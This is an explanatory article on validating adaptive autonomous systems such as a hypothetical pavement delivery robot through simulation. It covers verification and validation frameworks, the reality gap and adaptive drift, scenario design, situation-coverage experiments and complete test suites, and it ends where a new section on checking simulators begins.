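# Validating adaptive autonomous systems with modelling and simulation

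## What is validated, and why adaptation makes it hard

A simulation is a model that runs forward in time. For an autonomous vehicle, it is usually a program that calculates, moment by moment, what the vehicle's sensors would detect, how the vehicle would move and what the people around it would do. Engineers run the vehicle's control software in the simulation to see how it handles thousands of situations before it meets any of them on a street. What they learn depends on how closely the simulation resembles the world, so they check that too. Adaptive systems are harder to validate this way because their response to the same input can change during operation. After such a change, the system in use differs somewhat from the one that was tested.

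Suppose a company builds a delivery robot for city pavements. The robot keeps a braking margin, which is the spare distance between the point where it expects to stop and the nearest person. It adjusts this margin from experience, shortening it after a long run of uneventful encounters and lengthening it after a near miss. The company claims that the robot will hit a pedestrian in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. Testing this claim with street trials alone would be slow and would put people at risk, so the company turns to simulation. The robot is the system under test, and the simulator supplies everything else, including the pavement and the pedestrians.

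### The modelling and simulation community

The methods for judging a simulator come largely from researchers who study simulation itself. Their best-known meeting is the Winter Simulation Conference, co-sponsored by the Simulation Society of INFORMS, an American professional body for operations research. Its main contribution here is general method, especially the logic and statistics of deciding whether a model is good enough. Robert Sargent, an engineer at Syracuse University, presented *A Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* there in 1984. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) begins with an early era that ends in 1970. Robots are a small part of what the conference covers, and INFORMS's *2026 Winter Simulation Conference* page gives climate resilience as that year's theme.

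The Society for Modeling and Simulation International was founded in 1952, according to its page *Pioneering the Future of Simulation for a Better World*. It publishes two journals, one on defence modelling, and holds an annual conference. The call for papers for *ANNSIM '26 Annual Modeling Simulation Conference* (2026) lists tracks on machine learning and on digital twins, which are simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular piece of equipment. NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence runs MESAS, the only one of these conferences devoted entirely to autonomous systems.

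The Interservice/Industry Training, Simulation and Education Conference (I/ITSEC) brings the American armed forces together with their suppliers. Its speakers discuss how to get a simulation accepted for use in real decisions. Peterson, McAllister and colleagues (2024), for instance, described there how narrowly aimed experiments can fill gaps in the data behind a simulation, so that an authority can approve its use in buying equipment. The stakes are partly bureaucratic: US Department of Defense staff told the conference that 709 defence policies referred to modelling and simulation in April 2023, including 415 Air Force policies.

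### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that a model or system matches its specification. Validation means checking that a model represents reality, or that a system does its job, well enough for its intended use. If a programmer enters a robot's top speed in miles per hour where the code expects kilometres per hour, verification should catch the error. But if a designer wrongly assumes that pedestrians walk in straight lines and the code implements that assumption correctly, only validation can reveal the mistake.

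Accreditation is an authority's official decision that people may use a simulation for a stated purpose. *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) requires verification and validation throughout the life of any simulation that supports the Department of Defense's decisions, and accreditation for a specific use. Validation compares the simulation with a referent, which the document defines as "a codified body of knowledge" about the thing being simulated. For the robot's brakes, the referent might be stopping distances measured on wet and dry paving. The department's staff must also record which version of the simulation they checked. This is easy enough for a simulator, but a robot that retunes itself every night has no version to record unless its makers save and label copies of it.

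In 1981, Sargent drew a triangular diagram of how these checks fit together. In *Verification and validation of simulation models*, Sargent (2012) still prefers it to his more elaborate later version. The first corner is the problem entity, the part of the world being studied, which here is the robot among pedestrians. The second is the conceptual model, which describes that part of the world in mathematics, logic or diagrams. It might include an equation for braking and a rule for how people change course, but leave out dogs. The third is the computerised model, which is the conceptual model implemented as running code.

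A check belongs to each side of the triangle:

- Conceptual model validation runs between the world and the description. The modellers establish that their theories and assumptions are correct and that the description is reasonable for its purpose. Leaving out dogs may fail here.
- Computerised model verification runs between the description and the code.
- Operational validation runs between the code and the world. The modellers compare what the program puts out with what the real thing does, over the whole range of conditions for which they mean to use it.

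Sargent places data validity in the middle of the triangle, since wrong or missing measurements would make all of these checks unreliable. Modellers usually work through the triangle several times, and Sargent requires verification and validation again after any change to the model. This rule is easy to follow when people revise a model twice a year, but it would require continual testing of a machine that revises itself in service.

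In this scheme, a simulator is valid only for a particular use. The same simulator may predict very well how many parcels the robot delivers on one battery charge but be almost useless for predicting collisions, because the number of deliveries hardly depends on how a pedestrian sidesteps. If a model will be used for several questions, Sargent wants its validity determined separately for each, with the required accuracy set before modelling starts or very soon after. The Department of Defense asks for a written statement of intended use that covers the class of problem, how the simulation will be applied and the kind of output. For the robot, the statement might specify a decision on whether to allow deliveries in one city, based on many randomly varied runs, with the share of encounters that end in contact as the output.

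A model that is too inaccurate under one set of conditions is invalid for the range that includes them, but passing such checks under many sets of conditions does not guarantee that it will pass under the rest. Sargent depicts the cost of validation as rising ever faster as confidence grows, while each further gain in confidence is worth less to the user, so validation stops short of certainty. The developers often decide where to stop, but Sargent thinks it better to leave the decision to the users or, for large or risky projects, to an independent team. He would have that team work alongside the developers, since a complete outside check of a finished model is slow and very expensive.

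Defence engineers also sort simulations by what is real in them. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as in a field exercise. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment. The scheme doesn't quite fit autonomous machines, because it assumes that someone operates the equipment. For example, a real robot that brakes for a simulated pedestrian in its sensor feed falls between the categories.

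### Automated, autonomous and adaptive systems

An automated system carries out a sequence its engineers specified, such as a warehouse cart that follows a painted line and stops at each station. An autonomous system chooses its own actions to reach a goal, such as a delivery robot that finds its own way around a parked van. The robot with the self-adjusting braking margin is also adaptive, because it may respond differently to the same van and pedestrian next month.

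Ebert and Weyrich (2019) describe five steps from automation to autonomy, from low-level sensing and control up to cognitive behaviour. Adaptation does not fit neatly on this scale. A gearbox that retunes its shift points to suit the driver is adaptive but decides very little. A robot with fixed software may decide a great deal without being adaptive, even if the software contains a neural network, provided that its makers trained the network in the laboratory and then froze it. For testing, it is better to keep adaptation and autonomy separate, because complicated decisions make a system hard to test in a different way from behaviour that keeps changing. Many writers nevertheless count learning and adaptation as signs of autonomy, including Helle, Schamai and Strobel (2016) in *Testing of Autonomous Systems*.

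Adaptation itself takes several forms, and they are not equally troublesome.

*Parameter tuning* changes a number, such as the braking margin, without changing the software's structure. If the designers limit the margin to between half a metre and two metres, testers at least know the range they have to examine.

*Reconfiguration* changes which parts do what. When a wheel motor fails, for example, the robot might steer with the remaining wheels. There may be few enough configurations to test each one, but the transitions between them need separate tests.

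*Learning in operation* changes the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, for example by updating the weights of a neural network while the robot makes its rounds. The resulting rule depends on what the robot encounters, and the designers may be unable to list the possibilities.

*Change through interaction* can occur even when the robot's rules stay fixed. For example, pedestrians learn that the robot always gives way and start stepping out in front of it. If the robot learns too, each side adapts to the other. A simulator whose pedestrians behave as they did in the first week will then be wrong by the tenth week, even if the original validation was sound.

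Helle and colleagues at Airbus draw on earlier work on adaptive systems to explain why the usual ways of making software dependable fall short. A proof that a design meets its requirements covers the design and the code, but not knowledge the system acquires afterwards. Testing assumes that the system will behave in the field as it did on the test bench, but an adaptive system can change between runs and may fail a test it passed before. Fault tolerance, in which a system detects its own errors and recovers from them, needs a statement of correct behaviour, and nobody can write a complete one for a system meant to handle situations its designers did not foresee. This last objection seems too strong, though the other two are harder to answer. A monitor that stops a robot whenever a person comes within 30 centimetres can work without a complete statement of correct behaviour because it checks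 only one limit.

### The double problem

When the robot completes 100,000 simulated encounters with hardly a collision, the robot may be good, or the simulator may leave out the conditions in which the robot would fail. For example, the paving may always be dry, or the pedestrians may always look up. The number of collisions does not show which explanation is true, because it depends on both the robot and the simulator. A bad result is just as ambiguous, since a sound robot can fail in an unrealistically harsh simulator.

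Errors in the robot and the simulator can also cancel out. Suppose the robot's vision software overestimates distances by a tenth, and the simulated camera makes objects appear nearer than they should by about the same amount. In simulation the robot brakes at the right moment and passes the test. On the street, with a real camera, it brakes late.

Adaptation adds a second layer. The collision rate that matters to the public is the rate in the real world some time after the test, and it breaks up as follows:

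*later real rate = simulated rate at the test + (real rate at the test − simulated rate at the test) + (later real rate − real rate at the test)*

The company measures the first term. The first bracket is the reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in the world. The second bracket is drift, the change in the system's behaviour after the test, together with any change in the people around it. In an invented example, the simulator gives 0.5 collisions per 10,000 encounters, the reality gap adds 0.3 and drift adds 0.4. The total is 1.2, which makes the claim false even though none of the three figures looks alarming alone.

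Copying the robot's current software into the simulator every month and repeating the runs removes the drift term, but it replaces the old reality gap with a new one that nobody has measured, because the simulator's accuracy may depend on what changed in the robot. For example, a simulator may make the stopping distance 20 centimetres too short. If the simulated robot stops with a margin of one metre, the prediction that the real robot stops in time is still correct. If the simulated margin is only 10 centimetres, the simulator predicts a safe stop when the real robot would collide. Sargent notes that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and an adaptive robot can move itself from the first set to the second.

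The problem is worse if the robot adapts inside the simulator, because a forgiving simulator can then help create a fault as well as hide one. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, the robot has a long run of uneventful meetings and shortens the margin it keeps from pedestrians.

### What NASA and the US Air Force expected

Engineers had recognised much of this by the turn of the century. The Research Institute for Advanced Computer Science (RIACS), which worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, held a workshop at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 7 December 2000. *RIACS Workshop on the Verification and Validation of Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* (Pecheur, Visser and Simmons, 2001) records 42 invited participants, 28 specialists in verification and validation and 14 in autonomous and adaptive systems. NASA wanted spacecraft that could run themselves, because signals from deep space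 take too long for people on Earth to supervise every step, but its mission managers doubted that such spacecraft would be reliable. The organisers hoped to show NASA's engineers what checking techniques existed, and to show the specialists how complicated NASA's systems had become.

The nine participants in the session on adaptive systems observed that engineers mostly choose an adaptive controller when they have no good model of the thing it controls, which makes it hard to say what to verify the controller against. A simulator is itself such a model, so the reason for making a system adaptive is often also a reason to distrust the simulator used to test it. A simulator may still be good enough for a test without being good enough to design a controller from, but the company with the delivery robot would have to show that its simulator is good enough for the test.

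The group separated systems that learn before deployment from systems that keep learning in use, and agreed that the latter are much harder to check. For learning before deployment, the best available methods were statistics and black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs. The participants found these useful but unsatisfying because they guaranteed neither stability nor coverage. One proposal was to analyse what the system had learned, divide its operating range into regions where it behaves similarly, and test each one. For learning in use, the group could only sketch options: keep checking the system as it changes, prove that learning can never take it outside a safe region, or certify a whole class of learners at once. The group also warned that a neural network may forget old responses when its new experience is unrepresentative. The delivery robot, for example, could forget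 how to respond to children after a quiet winter with few of them on the pavements.

Pecheur and colleagues wondered whether then-current techniques could validate even ordinary systems with any success. They cited a separate workshop at Ames, where the formal methods group had given the problem "at least a 20 year horizon", which meant about 2020 at the earliest.

Ten years later the US Air Force made the same problem a research priority. Its *Technology Horizons* (2010) set out a plan for science and technology over the following two decades, based on a study led by Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist. The central finding was that the service could gain a great deal from autonomy, in speed and manpower, and that the largest technical obstacle in the near to middle term was establishing trust that could stand up to certification. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's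 *Chief scientist describes future technology*, Dahm told an audience that the service lacked both the tools and a broad understanding of how to validate what would be "essentially a near infinite system". There was also a worry that an adversary might gain a military advantage by fielding such systems without validating them.

The number of possible inputs makes adaptive systems hard to validate, but a bigger problem is how little engineers can infer from each test about untested conditions. The US Air Force argued that highly adaptive systems were "inherently unverifiable by today's methods" because they can face so many possible inputs that testers could never try more than an insignificant fraction. But an ordinary aircraft also meets more combinations of wind, weight and speed than anyone can test, and authorities still certify aircraft. Engineers can often reason from tested conditions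 to untested ones nearby. Pecheur and colleagues had noted that for linear systems, whose response grows in proportion to the input, a limited set of observations can mathematically cover whole regions of operation. This reasoning is weaker for non-linear controllers, and weaker still for adaptive ones, because even the same conditions need not produce the same behaviour twice.

The 2010 plan was more optimistic about timing than the NASA workshop, but not entirely consistent. In one passage, it called it reasonable to expect that, with more research, technologies for reliably validating even highly adaptable systems would arrive within the decade. In another, it allowed most of a decade or more just to understand the underlying theory. The plan also set 2017 as the date for demonstrating trusted, highly autonomous decision-making in a realistic air operations centre, with new validation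 methods to be developed in parallel. A Department of Defense working group (2018) still identified learning and adaptive software as the most difficult part of testing autonomous systems, and the US defence guidebook of September 2025 shows that official guidance was still being developed long after both forecast periods had ended.

The NASA group had also not known what to require of a system that learns in use, a problem that better tools would not solve. Such a system may be unsafe for a short time while it adjusts to a broken part, and the group could not say whether that was acceptable. They suggested, as a possible requirement, that the system return to a safe state within a fixed number of seconds. For the delivery robot, someone would have to choose that number and decide whether a collision during those seconds counts towards the 1 in 10,000.

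## Stating the claim and choosing the scenarios

### From a requirement to a claim

The company with the delivery robot might start from a requirement such as "the robot shall be safe around pedestrians". No test can settle this, because two engineers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the robot passed. To make the requirement testable, the company has to write down what decision the result will serve, where the claim is supposed to hold, what the testers will measure and what value counts as a pass. For example:

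- *Intended use:* the city council will use the result to decide whether to allow deliveries on its pavements for a year.
- *Operating conditions:* any pavement in the city at least 1.2 metres wide, at any hour, in any weather except snow, with any braking margin the robot's software can reach.
- *Measure:* the share of encounters in which the moving robot touches a pedestrian. An encounter begins when a person comes within five metres of the robot and ends when they are more than five metres apart again.
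- *Pass threshold:* at most 1 in 10,000, averaged over the mix of encounters the company expects in that year.

Small changes in this wording can change the verdict. If an encounter began at ten metres, the robot would have more encounters but the same number of collisions, so its collision rate would fall without anyone being safer. The word "moving" excludes people who trip over a robot that has stopped in their way, whom the council may want to count.

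The result also depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose the robot hits 0.5 people per 10,000 encounters in ordinary conditions and 60 per 10,000 on ice. If 1% of encounters are on ice, the average is about 1.1 and the robot fails. If 0.5% are, the average is about 0.8 and the robot passes, although it still hits about one in every 167 people it meets on ice. A council that cares about this would ask for a separate limit for icy conditions.

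The claim includes the phrase about the braking margin because the robot is adaptive. Without that phrase, the claim would cover only the margin the robot had on the day of the test.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that requirements describe what the system must achieve and leave open how, unless the method itself matters. Requirements should also specify which decisions the machine makes, the minimum capability needed and the constraints being assumed. The department wants test engineers involved at this stage, partly because plans written for human operators leave out much that people already know. For example, a robot's designers need to be told that it must not push through a funeral procession, which a human courier would know without instruction.

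### The experimental frame

Simulation theorists formalize such a statement as an experimental frame. *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V* (Zeigler and Sarjoughian, 2002) defines this as a specification of the conditions under which people observe a system or experiment with it. The frame turns the purpose of a study into something a computer can run. In Zeigler's theory, it has a generator that supplies the inputs, a transducer that observes the outputs and turns them into a measure, and an acceptor that checks whether a run met the conditions for being counted.

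For the robot, the generator would set the weather and send pedestrians along the pavement. The transducer would record the smallest gap between robot and person and whether they touched. The acceptor would discard a run in which snow fell, or in which a software error made a pedestrian appear half a metre in front of the wheels. The acceptor is the part most open to abuse, because engineers can reach almost any collision rate they like if they wait until they see a collision to decide that the run was unrealistic. They need to set the rules for discarding runs before they see any results.

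Zeigler and Sarjoughian illustrate the idea with forest fires. Firefighters at a fire want a detailed map of where it will have spread after, for example, five hours, so their frame supplies the known fuel, wind and terrain. Planners who want to prevent fires need a wider, less detailed landscape and a range of possible lightning strikes, winds and rainfall. Their output for each run may be just whether the fire reached the houses, and over many runs they can use these results to rank firebreak layouts.

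In this theory, a model is valid in a frame if no experiment the frame allows can distinguish it from the real system within a stated tolerance. A more restrictive frame allows fewer experiments, so a valid model is easier to find, as Zeigler and Sarjoughian note. The company can therefore make its simulator valid by restricting the frame to dry pavements in daylight, but the simulations then support only a claim about those conditions, and the company may be tempted to claim more.

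### Specifying correct behaviour

Collisions are easy to recognise, but much of what people want from an autonomous system is harder to define, because they are buying it to find solutions they have not worked out themselves. The defence guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. The requirements "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool" contradict each other, since the tool is an object. If engineers list the objects to avoid, the list will be incomplete. If they keep adding detail, they end up designing the behaviour themselves and leave the autonomy designer nothing to do. If they instead remove every requirement that seems untestable, the designer is left with only the broadest goals.

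The delivery robot has a milder form of this problem. A robot that never leaves the depot satisfies the collision claim, so the company needs a second requirement, perhaps that 95% of parcels arrive on time. The two requirements conflict whenever the robot meets a crowd, and someone has to decide how much lateness to accept for a given reduction in risk.

Designers also cannot foresee every path to harm. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) gives the hypothetical example of a courier robot that meets an ice-cream van with a large object mounted on its roof. The robot mistakes the object for a weapon, swerves across the road and goes through a garden fence. It may have met every requirement its designers wrote, because none of those requirements covered this situation.

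Even with a complete list of outcomes, people would disagree about which are worse. The simulation community has also taken up this problem. The Society for Modeling and Simulation International's *Modeling and Simulation of Complexity in Intelligent, Adaptive and Autonomous Systems 2017* (2017) opens with a paper by Levent Yilmaz, a computer scientist at Auburn University, on verifying and validating ethical decisions in autonomous systems. Yilmaz also observed, in *Quantum Cognition Models of Ethical Decision-Making in Human Behavior Simulation* (2017), that people in a dilemma draw on principles that reflect different and sometimes incompatible perspectives. Verification needs a specification, and the people writing one for ethical decisions may each hold conflicting principles.

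In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues at King's College London propose a way to test such decisions without first settling the disagreement. A program generates scenarios that bring ethical principles into conflict and runs the system in them. A second program, the test oracle, judges each response against an ethical model. Stakeholders review a selection of the verdicts and mark those they reject, and a learning program adjusts the model to fit. The cycle stops when the stakeholders have no more objections to the oracle's verdicts, though the system may still be failing many of the tests.

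The group offers templates for three kinds of ethical theory. The first scores actions against duties, the second adds up the consequences for everyone affected, and the third measures how closely the system resembles an exemplary agent, which the group calls a "robotic saint". The group illustrates the first with a self-driving car that has an ambulance behind it. Blocking the ambulance scores −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The oracle compares the car's action with the best one available and fails the car if the difference exceeds a tolerance. So the car should fail if it blocks the ambulance to avoid damaging another car, but pass if it does so to avoid hitting a person.

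The first verdict depends on the tolerance as well as the scores. The gap between blocking and scraping is 0.5, so the car fails if the tolerance is 0.4 and passes if it is 0.6. Akintunde and colleagues report no trials of their proposal. If it works, it will show people exactly what they disagree about, but a council would still have to choose the numbers.

### Ten factors at five levels

Suppose the company has settled its claim and must now decide which encounters to simulate. Its engineers list ten factors that could affect whether the robot stops in time: the grip of the paving, the light, rain or fog, the width of the pavement, its slope, the pedestrian's speed, the pedestrian's direction, the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, the number of other people nearby, and the robot's current braking margin. They give each factor five levels. For example, the paving may be dry,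 damp, wet, covered in leaves or icy, and the braking margin may take five values between half a metre and two metres.

Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten seconds of computing per encounter, one computer would need about three years to run each combination once. A thousand computers would need 27 hours, which is feasible. But one run shows little about a combination when the simulated pedestrian may step left or right at random, and each added factor multiplies the number of combinations by five. Thirteen factors give 1.2 billion combinations, and eighteen give 3.8 trillion.

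Military systems easily reach such numbers. The Department of Defense lists about ten factors for weather alone, then others for terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates, and puts the possible conditions and scenarios at "billions to trillions of combinations". It defines a system's coverage as the range of input conditions under which people understand the system, and calls a set of tests adequate if it samples that range thoroughly. Code coverage is a different measure, the share of a program's source code that its tests execute, and a test suite could execute every line of the robot's software without simulating ice.

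Engineers can cut the number of runs by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination, in the hope that most faults need only one or two conditions to appear. The paving and the light have 25 pairs of levels between them, and a run can contain only one of those pairs, so covering them takes at least 25 runs. The other factors can vary in the same runs, so the total stays small. Ten factors have 45 pairs of factors and 1,125 pairs of levels, and each run covers 45 pairs of levels.

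If each factor has five levels, 25 well-chosen runs can cover every pair of levels for up to six factors, but not for ten. To cover every pair, 25 runs would have to include each pair exactly once, so each level of each factor would occur in five runs. Any given run would then share its level of each factor with four other runs. These groups of four could not overlap, because a run that shared two levels with the given run would repeat a pair. Ten factors would therefore require 40 other runs, and there are only 24. In practice, a few dozen runs cover all the pairs for ten factors, and software can find a suitable set quickly.

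Pairwise testing saves runs but can miss faults that need three conditions at once. Suppose the robot hits people only when the paving is icy, the light is poor and the margin is at its shortest. Ten factors have 15,000 such triples of levels and each run contains 120 of them, so 40 runs contain at most 4,800, or 32%. A pairwise test of that size is more likely than not to miss the fault. It may even miss a fault that needs only two conditions, because the pair may occur in a single run in which the pedestrian happens to step aside.

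### Choosing which combinations to run

Pairwise testing is one of several designs, and they answer different questions.

| Design | How engineers build it | What it guarantees | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | Run every combination of levels | Every listed combination occurs | A few factors, or very cheap runs |
| Random sampling | Draw each run from a probability distribution | An unbiased failure rate for that distribution | Estimating a rate, or many cheap runs |
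| Space-filling design | Spread runs evenly through the factors' ranges | No large part of any single factor's range goes unsampled | Continuous factors and expensive runs |
| Combinatorial design | Pick runs until every pair (or triple) of levels has occurred | Every such pair or triple occurs at least once | Settings with distinct levels, and faults that need few conditions |
| Situation coverage | List situations, count which have occurred and steer towards the rest | A known share of the listed situations has occurred | Looking for situations the requirements forgot |

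The more runs the engineers can do, the less they gain from using a combinatorial design instead of random sampling. If they draw 50 runs at random from the robot's grid, with every level equally likely, they will miss about 146 of the 1,125 pairs on average, while a combinatorial design of similar size covers them all. With 500 random runs, they will almost certainly cover every pair, and they will cover about 98% of the triples as well.

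Random sampling is also the only one of these designs that gives a failure rate directly, and it does so only if encounters are drawn in the proportions found on real streets. A fifth of the encounters in the equal-level grid take place on ice, so the share that end in collision is a poor estimate of the share in an ordinary year.

The Latin hypercube is a common space-filling design. For 50 runs, the engineers divide each factor's range into 50 slices, use every slice once and combine the slices of different factors at random. The robot then runs with 50 different braking margins instead of the five in a grid, which helps if the danger begins at 0.6 metres and the grid jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. The basic version does not guarantee how well the runs cover pairs of factors. Engineers often use such designs to fit a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator.

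A company does not have to settle on one test design at the start. The Department of Defense recommends beginning with large batches of fast, simplified simulations to find the conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails. More tests there would add little, so the testers can use their slow, accurate runs on the uncertain region in between. When the accurate runs disagree with the fast ones, the fast model is usually wrong. If the robot is adaptive, the testers have to locate the uncertain region again whenever the margin changes.

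### Situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage because they thought the usual measures tracked the wrong things. Testers can check that every component of the software has run, but there may be no component for dealing with snow. They can check every written requirement, but none may cover snow. They can also run a set of fixed scenarios, but each is a single sequence of events, so they can miss what happens once the robot leaves the expected course. Situation coverage counts the circumstances outside the robot. A situation is a starting arrangement plus rules for how it may develop, so the robot and the people around it aren't limited to one sequence of events.

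Alexander and colleagues distinguish two scales. At the large scale, testers record what the set-up of a run contains, such as trees and a humpback bridge. At the small scale, they watch the run and record what the robot did, such as following another vehicle or overtaking a parked car. The large scale is much easier to plan for, but it is also easier to satisfy with worthless tests, since a run with a bridge in one corner of the map counts even if the robot never goes near it. For the delivery robot, "a child was present" is a weaker item of coverage than "a child ran out from behind a parked van while the robot was moving".

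Testers can also leave out combinations that cannot occur. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) sorts the factors that disturb a camera into five types, such as environment and change over time, and gives each type its own grid. After infeasible combinations are removed, each grid has between 12 and 108 cells, and the five together have 252. Crossing the grids would give about 80 million cells, so the small grids are practical only because they leave out most interactions between types. For example, testers may have tried a scratched lens and low sun separately but not together.

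Experiments have tested whether situation coverage finds more faults, and the results so far have been mostly disappointing. Hawkins and Alexander (2019) reported the first experiment in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*. They planted seven faults in the software of a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map. They described each map by three distances, such as the distance from the car's start to its target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 cells. One program generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. The other ran every map it generated, for the same amount of computing time. The first program filled about 80% of the cells and the second 36%, but the first was only very slightly better at finding the faults.

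In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic images and physics. They presented the results at MESAS, the NATO centre's conference. Their car had one camera and a neural network that recognised other vehicles, and it braked when another vehicle came too close. In each run it met a second car at a T-junction. They described the weather and road surface with eight factors, such as fog density and friction, each with six levels. They described the paths of the two cars with 12 junction situations. Their program counted how often it had used each level and made less-used levels more likely in the next run. A second program, used for comparison, chose at random.

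Under each method, the car did 100 runs as built and 100 more with each of three faults. The first fault made the car ignore anything its network was less than 95% sure was a vehicle. The second made it brake only for vehicles near the centre of the image, and the third only for vehicles that were extremely close. Even without a fault, the simple car crashed in 30 of its 100 runs under each method, so Tahir and Alexander counted only the crashes beyond those 30.

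| Extra crashes in 100 runs | Random choice | Situation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 1: too demanding about recognition | 39 | 28 |
| Fault 2: brakes only for central vehicles | 24 | 21 |
| Fault 3: brakes only at very short distance | 10 | 7 |

Random choice produced more crashes for every fault, though with 100 runs each the differences could be due to chance. Both methods revealed all three faults, so the table can compare them only on how often each fault caused trouble. Tahir and Alexander argue that situation coverage is useful because its failure rates were steadier and a better guide to which manoeuvres the car handled badly. Random choice spread its runs unevenly over the 12 junction situations, so some had failure rates of 100% based on very few runs. Their argument is fair, although 100 runs over 12 situations leave only about eight for each, so the rates under coverage are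 still rough.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the experiment with milder faults, which addresses the possibility that the original ones were too easy to find. For example, the faulty software now required 80% confidence to identify a vehicle instead of 95%, while the normal software required 70%. They expected coverage to do better this time, but random choice again revealed the faults more often.

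Simple arithmetic suggests why. If a program picks among 12 junction situations at random, with equal chances, it will almost certainly visit all of them within 100 runs, along with all six levels of every weather factor. Tahir and Alexander's program balanced each factor separately and did not track combinations, so it aimed for situations and weather levels that random choice would reach anyway. In the 2019 experiment, steering by coverage did reach many more cells, but those cells recorded distances on a map, while the planted faults concerned things like halved visual resolution and misplaced steering points. Covering a factor helps to find a fault only if the fault depends on that factor. Hawkins and Alexander admitted that they had chosen the distances mostly because they were easy to implement.

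In a later experiment, reported in *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) chose factors by how dangerous they were expected to be. The experiment tested the flight software of a simulated drone for underground mines. Expert rules gave each situation a risk score between 0 and 1. One rule, for example, treated a dark, narrow tunnel as riskier than a wide, bright one. The targeted method ran only situations that scored above 0.7. With five faulty versions of the software and ten runs of each, it detected the fault in 48 of 50 runs (96%), while random selection detected it in 12 of 50 (24%).

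This large difference is stronger evidence for aiming at danger than for coverage. Proma gives no figure for how the unaltered software performed in the same dark tunnels, so some of the 48 detections may reflect conditions in which any version would have performed poorly. The method would also miss a fault that appears only in easy conditions. A delivery robot that shortens its margin after a long quiet spell could have such a fault, because the quiet spell makes it dangerous.

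### When a finite set of tests proves correctness

All the designs above test only a sample of the possible conditions, so they leave some doubt about the rest. For certain software, a finite number of tests can remove that doubt. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) calls a set of tests complete if, under stated assumptions, every correct program passes all of them and every faulty program fails at least one.

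Their example is the controller of a driverless freight train. It receives the train's position and speed, the distance it has permission to travel and a warning if there is an obstacle, and it can accelerate, coast or brake. The inputs can take infinitely many values, but most of the differences don't matter. The controller behaves the same way at 9 and at 10 metres per second as long as both lie between the same limits. The method uses this in four steps:

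1. The engineers divide the inputs into classes within which the controller should treat every value alike. The train has 28 classes.
2. They reduce the model of the controller to a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them according to its input. The train's has six.
3. An established algorithm produces sequences of input classes that reach every state, try every class there and check which state the machine ends up in.
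4. The engineers replace each class with actual numbers and run the tests on the real code.

The train needs about 600 tests, none longer than four steps. Trying every possible sequence of four classes would take 614,656.

The guarantee holds only if the model describes the right behaviour, since the tests only compare the code with the model. The engineers must also know how many states the code has, because a hidden extra state might do something wrong that the tests never reach. In the simplest version, the code must also divide inputs into exactly the same classes as the model. Eder and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical software have to make the source code available, so engineers can check the last two conditions by analysing it. This analysis also keeps the number of tests manageable, because the number grows exponentially with the extra states the engineers have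 to allow for.

The method suits a single software module, but Eder and colleagues don't recommend it for a whole train. Some of the 600 tests describe physically impossible journeys, such as one in which the train is suddenly almost at its destination without having approached it. These tests are still useful for checking the code, but they don't show whether sensors, brakes and track work together. The engineers propose testing that with longer, realistic journeys, run partly in simulation and partly on the real train. The scheme is a proposal with a worked example, and it doesn't cover neural networks or systems whose behaviour evolves through learning.

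How much of this the delivery robot could use depends on what it adapts. If the robot only tunes its margin, the engineers can treat the margin as one more input. The rule "brake when the distance to the nearest person is less than the stopping distance plus the margin" stays the same for every value, so a complete set of tests could prove that the code follows it, and the proof would still hold after any retuning. It would not show that a margin of half a metre is enough on ice, because that depends on the physical world rather than the code. If the robot learns the rule itself, the number of states and the boundaries between classes may change overnight, and the proof would then no longer hold.

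### Factors that nobody listed

Coverage is the share of a chosen list of scenarios that has been tested. The delivery robot's testers could run all 9,765,625 combinations and report full coverage without simulating a dog on a long lead, because dogs are not among the ten factors. Proma and Alexander describe two people carrying a large sheet of glass down a corridor. A courier robot detects both people, mistakes the space between them for a gap and drives into the glass. A grid with a factor for the number of people nearby would include this encounter under "two" and count it as covered once any two people had walked past.

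This assumes what Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis, that the system behaves alike, or at least fails alike, in all the situations that share a cell. They think a coverage measure needs a theory of why its cells are the right ones, perhaps based on what has caused trouble for similar machines. They would not rely on any coverage measure alone, but they see some value in drawing up the list, because writing down kinds of terrain, weather and road user makes people think of cases they had overlooked. Testers who start from the surroundings are also less likely to repeat the mistakes of the designers, who started from the machine.

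A list of test conditions that was adequate during testing can become incomplete when an adaptive system later changes its behaviour. In an example from the Department of Defense, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Ground colour had not previously affected where the vehicle drove, so testers would have been right to leave it off the list.

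## Checking the simulator against reality

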